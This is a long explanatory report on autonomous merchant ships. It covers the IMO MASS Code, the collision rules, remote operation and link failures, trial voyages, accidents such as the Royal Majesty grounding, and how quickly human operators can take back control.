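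The officer on the tanker may not know that software is steering the other ship, because IMO prescribes no special light or signal for autonomous ships. IMO also gives them no privilege over conventional ships, so other ships don't have to keep clear of them just because they are autonomous. If the container ship had no crew, a remote operator could answer a radio call from the tanker's officer, because a remote control station should be able to communicate through the ship.

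### Can software practise good seamanship?

With only two ships in sight, a computer can usually work out from the angles which one must give way. Other parts of COLREG depend on judgement. Rule 2 makes the shipowner, master and crew responsible for taking the precautions required by the ordinary practice of seamen, and allows a ship to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. Rule 8 requires due regard to good seamanship. The MASS Code requires software to act in accordance with COLREG, but does not explain how it should meet the rules that depend on judgement.

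The rules can also conflict. COLREG governs encounters between pairs of ships, so when three meet, one may have to hold its course for the second and turn for the third. An experienced officer slows down early to avoid this. Other cases depend on understanding what an object means. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation models on the bridge* that collision-avoidance software works from positions, speeds and coded rules, and does not interpret a flag that warns of divers or recognise that a nearby vessel is on fire.

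One way to meet the standard is to avoid most of the hard cases. The operational envelope can include a limit on the number of ships nearby, above which a person takes control. Another way is to replay recorded encounters and compare the software's choices with those of experienced officers. This is a fair measure of ordinary practice where the officers agree, but they may well disagree in rare and confusing encounters, where judgement matters most.

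Seaways' *MASS* raises the different objection that people at sea are careful partly because they want to stay alive. One reason masters refuse to leave port in bad weather is their own safety. Software has no such motive, and a remote operator has the master's training but is not in danger. The objection has some merit, though the effect is hard to measure and the motive is not always enough. The crew of the *Viking Sky* crossed Hustadvika in a storm with too little lubricating oil in the tanks, even though their own lives were at risk.

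### The master ashore

The IMO requires one human master to be responsible for the ship at any time. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, and each must have enough time to understand the situation before taking command. The master may be ashore, but if there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be on board too.

Read literally, that last rule conflicts with the chapter on rescue. In 2025 the committee decided that ships without crew should be able to assist people in distress, according to MarineLink. The adopted code also provides for survivors on board to talk to a remote operations centre. Once a survivor climbs aboard, the ship carries a person while its master is in an office. The drafters probably had crew and technicians in mind, but the binding version should make that clear.

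A ship may have only one master at a time, but the code sets no limit on how many ships one master may command. A centre that operates several ships needs a separate safe manning document for each, and a joint watch plan approved by every flag administration involved. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A master commanding three ships could do this for only one of them. The committee saw no need, at this stage, for separate provisions on which of a master's tasks someone else may carry out.

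Anyone responsible for managing the ship's operations should "always be able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Hardly any takeover could meet that standard, since even a handover between two alert officers on a bridge carries some risk. IMO also asks that the person have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume control, but it does not say how much time is ample or who should decide.

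COLREG requires a ship to take avoiding action "in ample time", meaning early enough for the turn to work. In the MASS Code, the same phrase must also allow time for a person to understand the situation. If the tanker is detected at six miles, the officer has eight minutes before the ship must turn. If a faulty radar detects it only at three miles, the officer has about 28 seconds. Experiments on people taking over from automation cast doubt on whether 28 seconds is enough.

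A good reason not to put one number in an international code is that a small ferry can stop within a few lengths, while a loaded tanker may need miles. But without any number, a surveyor has nothing to test. The concept of operations could give a takeover time for each function and require the alert to come at least that long before the last safe moment to act. In the example, a takeover time of three minutes would require the ship to detect the tanker at four miles or more. If the radar could not do that, the ship would have to slow down or enter a fallback state.

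### When the link breaks

Suppose the same ship now sails without a crew, and its master works in a remote operations centre connected to it through two satellite terminals. IMO asks that a single failure leave the connection at full capacity, so if one terminal fails, the other must be able to carry all the traffic. Suppose that one terminal fails and then the other does too.

What a ship should do after losing its connection depends on its operational envelope. If the envelope requires a connection in that area, the ship has left the envelope and should enter a fallback state. Otherwise, the ship may continue with the plan that the master approved and keep changing course for tankers by itself. IMO allows both because it calls for a fallback state after a lost connection only "when necessary". But if communication is lost after a security incident, the ship should enter a fallback state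 and be able to stay there until secure contact returns.

When the link between the ship and its remote operators fails, several of the code's provisions become impossible to satisfy. The ship should notify the operators that it is in a fallback state, but the notice has to travel over the broken link. The master is still responsible and should have the means to intervene, and the operators should always be able to take over, but neither can control the ship without the link.

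IMO changed the override rule between the 2024 draft and the adopted text. The draft, as quoted by Christensen and colleagues, required navigation automation to be "capable of being overridden at all times". The adopted text drops "at all times" and calls for override "from location(s) where control of navigation can be exercised". When the link to an uncrewed ship is down, no such location exists, so the ship can arguably comply even though nobody can override it. The change matters little on a crewed ship, since the bridge is normally such a location. Both versions also call for a person to be able to take control immediately.

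The new wording is more realistic, because no designer can guarantee a radio link that never fails. A strict reading of "always able and prepared" would rule out uncrewed ships, and IMO cannot have meant that, since it also asks for machinery that tolerates a lost connection. In practice, the fallback state has to replace a person who can't intervene, so its details matter. For example, IMO asks that the ship be able to drop its anchor "autonomously or remotely" in a fallback state. An anchor that only a remote operator can release would meet that requirement, but the operator couldn't release it while the link is down.

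A working link is also a risk, because anyone who takes over the remote operations centre can override the ship. Making the software easier to override therefore makes the ship's safety depend more on knowing who is giving the commands. IMO asks for a separate way to cut off a compromised centre, after which the ship enters a fallback state or another control location takes over, possibly on the ship itself. This means the ship may have to refuse commands from its own centre, and a false alarm would lock out its rightful master.

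Handovers between two centres have a similar weakness. IMO asks that only one location control the ship at a time and that control never lapse during the transfer. If the link fails halfway through, staff at each centre may believe the other has control.

### What each country decides

Ordinary cargo ships face few limits on where they may sail, apart from those for draught and ice. Under the MASS Code, an autonomous ship's approval covers a particular area, traffic level and range of weather. The law firm DAC Beachcroft calls this difference fundamental. The flag administration decides whether a ship meets these conditions, approves the division of tasks between people and software, and determines how many people the ship needs on board and ashore. Two administrations could therefore give the software on identical ships different authority under the same code.

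The flag administration may treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the rules for watchkeeping at sea can apply to an operator in an office. IMO records that one delegation objected that nobody had enough experience with such centres to decide this, but the working group kept the provision.

National practice has developed in different ways. In Britain, the Society of Maritime Industries, a trade association, publishes a voluntary code, the *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024), which had reached its eighth version before IMO adopted its own code. Japan's approach centres on large trials. Its MEGURI 2040 project, now in a second stage with four ships and two remote operations centres, is meant to lay the regulatory and technical groundwork for commercial service. Japan has also proposed a standard feedback form for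 the experience-building phase, which would make ships from different countries easier to compare.

Approval by the flag administration may not be enough near another country's coast. During the committee's debate in May, one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. A ship allowed to change course by itself to avoid tankers on the high seas could therefore still need an officer on board to enter port.

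## How have ships that steer themselves performed so far?

The best-known self-steering cargo ships still carry officers, both in harbour and at sea. Most vessels that sail with nobody on board are small survey boats, and most reported accidents involve boats of about that size.

### Norway's moving deadline

In 2017 the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara and the technology firm Kongsberg announced an electric container ship, the *Yara Birkeland*, for short coastal trips from Yara's factory. They planned to sail it with a crew in 2018, steer it remotely from 2019 and let it sail by itself in 2020, gCaptain reported. The ship entered service in 2022. About eighteen months later, its project manager was aiming for autonomy within another two years, according to Maritimedanmark.dk's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*. Kongsberg says the crew has shrunk from five to three, but people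 remain on the bridge at all times because the law requires it. Staff at a remote operations centre in Horten monitor the ship and can take over the steering.

So far one job has moved ashore, that of chief engineer. In 2024 Kongsberg began a trial in which a single chief engineer in an onshore centre looks after the *Yara Birkeland* and two electric cargo vessels, *Marit* and *Therese*. The job was easy to move because a chief engineer already spent much of the day watching automated systems on screens. The developers next want to bring the navigator ashore, then the captain, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. *Marit* is meant to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but in mid-2026 it was still waiting for final approval and had two people on board who could take control. SINTEF describes both the technology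 and the rules as immature, so the delay doesn't show how close the software is to being ready.

In May 2026 SINTEF, Kongsberg and their partners demonstrated in the same fjord how one crew ashore could manage several ships. The crew sees only the most important information until a ship needs help, and then the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes responsibility for some of them. How many staff this saves therefore depends on how often that happens, which a short demonstration can't reliably show.

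### Japan's "crewless" ships have crews

Japan has gone further on ordinary commercial routes. Under its MEGURI2040 project, the passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* started autonomous service in December 2025 among the islands of the Seto Inland Sea. The container ship *Genbu* followed in January 2026 between Kobe and Tokyo, and in March the cargo ship *Hokuren Maru No. 2* started between Hitachi and Hokkaido, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026). The Hokkaido route has fog, rough weather and many fishing boats, so Japan's record will include difficult conditions.

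The foundation, which pays for most of the project, calls these operations "crewless", but the project's director, Satoru Kuwahara, says in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026) that people stay on the ship. The bridge can be empty when conditions permit, he says, and people step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes unstable. The project calls this equivalent to "Level 4", a term borrowed from self-driving cars because shipping has no agreed scale of its own.

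Inspectors gave the ferry's navigation system more authority in two steps. After the first inspection, in July 2025, a person had to be involved in every task the system performed. After the second, in December, the ship could operate with only its ordinary crew, without the developers on board. Even then, JST, Japan's science agency, reported that the ferry's operator said it would make full use of the system once the crew knew it better. A ship can therefore be in "autonomous service" while an officer does much of the steering. NYK, the shipping company with a leading role in the project, also chose a new car carrier for the system. On that ship, though, the system makes turns under the crew's supervision, and the crew can switch to manual steering immediately.

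A typical coastal cargo ship has six watchkeepers, who work in pairs. Kuwahara's plan for reducing crews would replace one of each pair with software, leaving three people. The software would do part of the lookout's work, but the ship would lose the second person, who might have noticed something that the software or the remaining officer missed.

### 107 avoidances and about 100

In early 2022 the Japanese container ship *Suzaku* sailed 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back. According to MarineLink, it was fully autonomous for 99% of the 40-hour voyage and manoeuvred 107 times to avoid collisions on the outbound leg.

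The ship steered itself for all but 24 minutes, or 1%, of the trip. If the outbound leg took half the total time, the ship made an avoidance manoeuvre about every eleven minutes on that leg. The 24 minutes could therefore have included two typical encounters or the two hardest of the trip, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

That May, the gas carrier *Prism Courage* left Texas for South Korea with navigation software that could steer the ship as well as recommend a course. The software came from Avikus, a subsidiary of the shipbuilder HD Hyundai. MarineLink's *LNG Carrier Sails from US to South Korea Using Autonomous Navigation* reported that two ship classification societies monitored the 33-day crossing in real time, and that Avikus said the system had recognised nearby ships and avoided collision about 100 times. But the system was active for only about half of the 20,000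 kilometres, and Avikus did not specify which half. The Drive wrote that it was probably mostly open ocean.

*Suzaku* avoided something roughly every four kilometres and *Prism Courage* roughly every hundred. Traffic near Tokyo explains much of the difference. Different definitions of an avoidance could also explain some of it, since one company might count a slight change of course for a ship eight miles away and another might count only a turn that prevented a close pass.

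Crew takeovers are just as hard to compare. The log may record no takeovers in a canal because an officer switched the software off before entering it, and it may record one elsewhere because an officer took the wheel when a fishing boat looked odd, even though the software might have avoided the boat safely. The Nippon Foundation's account of the commercial services gives dates, routes and certificates, but not the number of crew takeovers. Comparing counts would require a fixed definition of a takeover, the reason for each one, and the hours and traffic in which the software was steering.

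### How software chooses a turn

The makers' exact methods differ, but in a common design, the software tracks nearby vessels and predicts how close each will come. It then simulates possible combinations of course and speed, scores each for risk and rule-breaking, and picks the one with the lowest score.

To predict how close another vessel will come, the software takes its position relative to the ship, *r*, and its velocity relative to the ship, *v*. If neither vessel changes course or speed, then

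time to closest approach = −(r · v) / |v|²

closest distance = |r + v × time|

In the earlier example, the container ship is heading north at 15 knots, and the tanker is six miles away (3.3 miles to the east and 5.0 to the north) on a collision course at 14 knots. If the software tried a turn of 20 degrees to starboard, the tanker would move relative to the ship at 18.2 knots westwards and 19.2 southwards. The formulas then give a closest distance of 1.1 miles in about 13 minutes.

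Suppose a small fishing boat is also lying still, four miles away and 44 degrees off the starboard bow. The software adds 10 penalty points for each tenth of a mile that either vessel comes within one mile. It adds 40 for failing to give way or for crossing ahead of the tanker, 15 for a turn too small for the tanker's officer to notice easily, and half a point per degree for the detour. All these weights are invented.

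| Option | Closest to tanker (miles) | Closest to boat (miles) | Risk | Rules | Detour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 2.8 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 140 |
| 20° to starboard | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 40° to starboard | 2.1 | 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| 60° to starboard | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 30° to port | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0 | 40 | 15 | 55 |

The 40-degree turn, which worked well for the tanker alone, now takes the ship too close to the boat. The software turns the ship 20 degrees, but it would have turned it 60 if the designer had set the penalty for a small turn at 25 points instead of 15. An engineer therefore makes some of the judgments that COLREG calls good seamanship when choosing the weights, long before the voyage. An officer with a veto sees only the resulting turn.

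Real software also needs a model of how the ship moves, because a large ship takes minutes to turn and longer to slow down. The tracks are also uncertain. An error of five degrees in the tanker's estimated course changes the predicted 1.1 miles by about a quarter of a mile. The software repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive, and with scores as close as 25 and 30 it could switch back and forth between the two turns and confuse the tanker's officer. Designers can prevent this by adding a penalty for changing the plan.

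Tests of autonomous navigation software are becoming more standardized. In October 2026, the Dutch research institute MARIN ran a program from the company Robosys through 55 benchmark encounters in a simulator, including crossings and encounters with several ships at once, according to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026). MARIN's test system is meant to be able to validate such programs only "once mature". Two months earlier, Kei, a vice president of the classification society ABS, wrote in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that there was still no common benchmark for judging autonomous navigation. He also noted that trials at sea cannot cover every situation. That is a good reason to use simulators, but they test a program only on the kinds of problems that someone thought to include.

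### An empty bridge in an empty ocean

Avikus is now studying a way to leave the bridge unattended for part of a voyage. In June 2026 it agreed on a concept study with ABS, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the shipowner Polaris Shipping for a very large ore carrier of 325,000 tons, which spends much of its time far from land. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the bridge would be empty only under defined low-risk conditions, such as an ocean passage.

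Polaris will use records from its ships, including how quickly crews respond, to decide where to draw the boundary between human and automated operation. Avikus will define what the navigation system must do, HD Hyundai will work out changes to the ship, and ABS will review the safety of the whole concept. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* adds that the partners want an ocean passage with light traffic. The study will produce a technical publication and will not itself show how well an empty bridge works.

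Under such a scheme, a ship's software gains and loses authority as the ship moves. It might keep the watch alone in mid-ocean but have to call an officer when another ship comes within a set distance. Near a coast, someone might always have to be on the bridge.

That distance depends largely on how quickly the crew can respond. If an officer needs ten minutes to wake up, reach the bridge and understand what is happening, a ship closing at 24 knots will have covered four miles. In the earlier example, the container ship had to turn at least 2.8 miles away to pass a mile clear, so the alarm would have to sound at 6.8 miles. An ore carrier turns more slowly and would need the alarm earlier.

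Radar can usually detect a large ship at that distance, but a small fibreglass boat may not show up until it is much closer. If the radar misses the boat, the software neither avoids it nor counts it as traffic, so the software keeps its authority to sail alone. Limits based on the ship's position are safer in this respect, because they don't rely on the sensors that detect boats.

### The boats that nobody saw

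Uncrewed boats already work offshore in some numbers. *Autonomy Offshore* (Reiner, 2026) reports that smaller craft survey the seabed and inspect cables today, while crewless ocean cargo ships remain a longer-term prospect. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes crewless patrol vessels in the Middle East, several of which work at once while operators in one control centre ashore watch and step in when needed. Haagensen runs a division of the company that operates the vessels.

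On 10 August 2024, a motor yacht on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot uncrewed boat that was collecting water samples for the US ocean agency NOAA. The $186,000 boat was a total loss, and it got stuck in one of the yacht's propeller units, bringing the yacht's damage to $100,000 (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the boat had been difficult to detect and that nobody had monitored it properly (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The board also found no standard for how visible such boats must be or how they should avoid collisions, and it made six recommendations.

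A similar accident happened in a British wind farm on 19 September 2025. The *Iceni Legend*, a 22-metre boat that takes technicians to the turbines, collided with the X18, an uncrewed survey boat less than five metres long. The X18 sank, and the larger boat returned to port taking on water through its bow. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch has looked at whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, but its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) gives no cause yet. A confidential account in CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* may well describe the same accident. In that account, the crewed boat was heading into the sun's glare and its crew did not see the low boat ahead.

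These collisions are weak evidence about how well software chooses its turns. They show more clearly that a crewed vessel may fail to see a very small one, and that people assigned to keep watch remotely may not be watching. A 135-metre container ship is much easier to see, but it would do far more damage if its own watch failed.

Two US Navy tests of autonomous boats off California went wrong in the summer of 2025. DefenseScoop reported that on 23 June the Navy stopped a test early and called for help to rescue a tugboat captain from the water. Reuters later reported that an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. In July, a drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents combined human error with software failures,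 including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and the boatbuilders declined to comment, so that explanation comes from one unnamed source. If the source is right, testing the navigation software by itself would not have been enough, because the fault lay partly in the connection between the software that chose the commands and the systems that carried them out.

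Crewed ships also have accidents that software might prevent. In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit an anchored tanker off the English coast at about 16 knots, and one of the *Solong*'s crew died. gCaptain reported that investigators found neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. Software that tracked the tanker and sounded an alarm could have helped, even without authority to turn the ship. One accident doesn't show that autonomous ships are safer on average, and comparing collision counts would be misleading because crewed ships sail vastly more miles.

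A person's decision can also take an uncrewed boat outside its limits. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* retells another confidential case, in which an uncrewed survey boat was working in worsening weather. The marine team was concerned, but the mission continued under commercial pressure, beyond the boat's planned limits, and the boat capsized on the way home in a busy stretch of water. Better collision avoidance would not have prevented the capsize. A boat with the authority to turn for home at its weather limit might have got back, provided that the people ashore could not extend the mission again.

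## Can a supervisor take back control in time?

The survey boat's team had some warning because the weather worsened gradually. A remote operator who has to prevent a collision may have less than a minute, and part of that time passes before the operator knows anything is wrong.

### Where the seconds go

A takeover has several steps, and the ship keeps moving during all of them. The table shows how long each step might take on a cargo ship travelling at 12 knots, about 6.2 metres per second. The times are invented.

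| Step | What happens | Seconds | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software recognises a situation it cannot handle | 10 | 62 |
| Alert | Operator hears the alarm and finds the right screen | 5 | 31 |
| Awareness | Operator works out where the ship is and what the others are doing | 60 | 370 |
| Decision | Operator chooses a turn | 15 | 93 |
| Command | Operator takes control and enters the turn | 5 | 31 |
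| Link | Picture travels to shore, command travels back | 2 | 12 |
| Response | Ship begins to swing | 60 | 370 |
| Total | | 157 | 969 |

The link delays both the picture the operator sees and the commands the operator sends back. Two seconds of delay hardly matter in open water, but they make it difficult to steer alongside a quay. Few hazard analyses of autonomous ships consider the connection to shore, according to the literature reviews that Neurohr and colleagues cite.

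The first row is the least certain. If the software doesn't detect a problem, no alarm sounds and the operator has to notice it unaided, which could take hours.

Published takeover times are hard to compare because researchers start and stop timing at different steps. Car experiments usually measure from the alert to the driver's first action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. But a driver is already at the wheel, the car responds almost at once, and a first touch of the brake doesn't prove that the driver has understood what is happening on the road.

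### Twenty seconds or sixty

The most detailed experiment on ships comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which built a small autonomous passenger ferry to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) put 32 people in charge of a simulated version, half of them licensed navigators and half regular video game players. They watched one ferry or three for either 5 or 30 minutes before something went wrong, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to prevent a collision. Only some had a decision support system that warned them.

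*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) worked out how many people took control of a ferry in time to prevent a collision in a well-designed test. The ferry detected a boat 40 metres away and slowed to a stop to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat coming at about 5 knots. The second boat hit the ferry unless the operator took over.

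| Time available | Ferries | Warning | Took over in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | Yes | 100% |
| 20 seconds | One | No | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | Yes | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | No | 0% |
| 60 seconds | One or three | Yes or no | 100% |

With 32 people spread over eight combinations, a result of 75% may well mean three people out of four, so only the general pattern deserves much weight. Ten runs ended in a collision before the operator took over.

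Three more ended in a collision afterwards. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how good each takeover was, and counted it as adequate if the ferry was still more than about 15 metres from both boats, the combined length of the two vessels. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the chance of an adequate takeover was about 69% when people had 60 seconds to take over and 20% when they had 20 seconds. Everyone with a minute pressed the button in time, but nearly a third probably did so when a boat was already very close.

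The navigators did no better than the gamers, but steering an 8-metre ferry with a joystick at 3 knots uses little of what a ship's officer has learned. Half an hour of watching left participants bored but did little harm to their performance, though a night shift is much longer. Participants also knew they were in a test, and the experimenters made sure they could see and hear the warning, so the detection and alert steps probably went better than they would in real operation at night.

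Takeovers appear to need more time on larger vessels. Christensen and colleagues cite early results from Shyshova and colleagues (2024), which suggest that takeovers on highly automated inland vessels will last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds.

### Three minutes to the bridge

The supervisor of an automated ship is in some ways like a captain asleep in a cabin, who plays no part in running the ship until somebody calls. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) used this comparison in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asking 47 master mariners how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide what to do. They answered 2.9 minutes on average for an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 1.1 kilometres in 2.9 minutes.

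The captains also described the most stressful call of their careers. On average they needed 3.1 minutes to respond and had 8.1 minutes before it was too late, but the slowest captain in the survey needed ten minutes in an emergency. There was practically no correlation between years at sea and response time.

These times are recollections, and captains who arrived too late may have been less willing to answer the questionnaire. The times also include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator at a desk would not have to make. But a captain gets a briefing from the officer on watch. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, while only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective. An operator taking over a ship with no crew would at first have only the alarms and screens.

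The MASS Code has an "ample time" rule but does not define the term. Under that rule, a faulty radar left the container ship's officer 28 seconds to act. Some of the people in Trondheim would have managed in that time with one slow ferry and a clear warning. An officer already watching the tanker might manage too. But 28 seconds is too short for a captain in a cabin or an operator busy with another ship.

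### One operator, three ships

Suppose that one operator supervises three ships, each ship raises two alerts an hour, and each alert takes six minutes to resolve. That makes 36 minutes of work in every hour, so the operator is busy 60% of the time. A manager planning shifts might think this left plenty of slack. But if the alerts come at random, 60% of them come while the operator is still dealing with an earlier one. When the operator takes them in order, the average delay before anyone looks at an alert is

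average wait = u × s / (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the share of time the operator is busy and s is the time each alert takes. With u at 0.6 and s at six minutes, the wait is 4.5 minutes, in which a ship at 12 knots covers 1.7 kilometres. The wait grows much faster than the fleet. It is two minutes for two ships and twelve for four, and with five the operator never catches up.

A good operator would deal with the most urgent alert first, which helps, but identifying it also takes time. Real alerts are more likely than random ones to occur together because they have common causes. One fog bank or satellite fault can set off alarms on all three ships at once.

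### Why supervision gets worse with practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several *ironies of automation* in a paper of that name. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but leave people the parts that are too hard to automate. They also ask these people to check that the automation works, although people are poor at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. Supervisors get less practice as the automation improves, yet they need more skill than an ordinary operator when they take over, because something unusual has happened.

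Supervisors lose awareness of the current situation as well as skill. An officer who has been steering for an hour knows which fishing boat keeps changing course, but someone who takes over from software has to learn such things from scratch. This is why the awareness row in the table is so long.

Misplaced trust is harder to correct because trusting the automation is usually sensible. It has worked for thousands of hours, and each quiet watch is more evidence that it works. But a quiet watch looks the same whether the system is healthy or has failed silently.

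Sign-off has a similar problem. Suppose software asks an operator for approval 20 times a shift, and one request in 1,000 is bad. The operator will see a bad one about every 50 shifts. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time and would answer faster than a careful colleague. The log would record the same click for both. The engineers on the *Viking Sky* had fallen into this habit with their oil alarms, which they acknowledged and then ignored.

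A company can measure how often operators approve requests without reading them by slipping in some that ought to be refused, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage X-rays. The software must block these test actions even if the operator approves them. Frequent tests would also give operators a reason to keep reading the requests.

### Seventeen miles off course

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where the watch officers thought it was. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

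About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. The NTSB later explained that the autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted sideways at an average of about half a knot for more than 33 hours, too slowly for anyone to feel.

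The crew plotted the ship's position on the chart every hour, and the master came to the bridge several times to compare the plots with the map on the radar display. But the plots and the map both relied on the same GPS receiver, so they matched even though both were wrong. A separate radio receiver was working and would have revealed the error, but MarineLink reports that the officers consulted it only if they knew that the GPS had failed. The depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of zero.

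That evening the chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. After dark, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights where there should have been none. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, he also did nothing when a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead".

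The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, as well as the company's training and the design of the bridge system. *On Your Watch*, a reanalysis of the accident published by the Nautical Institute, objects to asking how the crew could have been so careless, because we ask that already knowing the outcome. That objection is fair for the chief officer, whose radar target matched his expectations in every respect. The second officer is harder to excuse, because he had reports from people looking out of the window.

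At any time in those 33 hours, an officer could have switched off the autopilot and steered the ship by hand, but no one saw a reason to.

### Who has the helm?

The crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* lost track of which station was steering before the ship collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* off Singapore on 21 August 2017. No autonomous software was in charge of the ship. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

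Touchscreens on the bridge of the USS John S. McCain let the crew transfer steering and throttle control between stations. While reassigning these controls in heavy traffic, the crew accidentally moved the steering from the helm to the neighbouring lee helm station, as Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* explains. When the wheel did nothing, the helmsman concluded that the steering had failed, although the ship could be steered from another station throughout. The system was in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Ships & Ports' *John S. McCain*. Mismatched throttles then helped to swing the ship to port, into a tanker's path.

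The ships collided within three minutes of the start of that turn, about as long as Wróbel's captains need to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. The tanker's master also responded too late. He saw the destroyer turning but assumed it would pass ahead, and the engine lever did not reach "stop" until 40 seconds after the impact, according to Singapore's official report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018).

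The findings reprinted by PassageMaker show that the destroyer's written procedures didn't describe how to transfer control between stations and that its crew had not learned to do it reliably. A remote operations centre will routinely transfer control between desks, between centres, and between people and software.

Taking control quickly can also do harm. In July 2006 the second officer of the cruise ship *Crown Princess* thought the ship was turning too fast, switched off the automatic steering and took the wheel. He had the authority, time and controls to intervene, but his steering made things worse. The ship heeled to about 24 degrees, injuring 298 people, according to the NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008).

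### Ways to gain time

Better displays could shorten the longest human step in the time budget. In Trondheim, people who received a warning did better than those who didn't, which is direct but limited evidence. After the *Royal Majesty* accident, the NTSB stressed that a display must make clear which source of position is in use, a cheap change that might have prevented the grounding. More ambitious ideas have had less testing. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and finds that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. It proposes a display that estimates how overloaded the operator is and adjusts how much it explains, but reports no trial of it. Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* reports that NTNU's researchers have taken a remote-operation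 workstation through seven rounds of design.

Earlier alerts give the operator more time to take over. *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels* (Hornig, Moser and colleagues, 2024) proposes warning the operator in steps before a takeover becomes necessary. But earlier predictions are less certain, so more of the alerts turn out to be unnecessary. If warning three minutes sooner doubled the alerts on our three ships to four an hour each, the operator would have 72 minutes of work in every hour, at six minutes per alert. Many early alerts would take less time than that to dismiss, but an operator who dismisses most alerts is likely to start dismissing necessary ones too.

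Giving each operator fewer ships is the best-supported response. In Trondheim, people performed worse when they supervised three ferries instead of one. For a student thesis at Leiden University, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, 13 people monitored one, three or six vessels, using a display that failed to support awareness of more than one. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels under realistic conditions. Owners will resist this, because replacing each ship's bridge officer with a dedicated remote operator saves little money.

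Operators could instead share a fleet, as in SINTEF's demonstration in the Oslofjord. A standard queueing formula predicts that two operators sharing six ships would both be busy when about 45% of new alerts arrived, compared with 60% for one operator with three ships. But each operator would know each ship less well, so regaining awareness would probably take longer.

The ship can also give the operator more time by making a cautious manoeuvre, such as slowing down or holding position. If a ship at 12 knots loses half its speed evenly over three minutes, it travels about 280 metres less than if it had kept its speed, and about 560 metres less over the next three minutes at the lower speed. Christensen and colleagues tested this arrangement on a real boat in a harbour, with a vision-language model choosing the manoeuvre and an operator able to take over by joystick. But a cautious manoeuvre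 can also cause the emergency, as it did when the ferry in the NTNU simulator stopped for the first boat, which put it in the way of the second.

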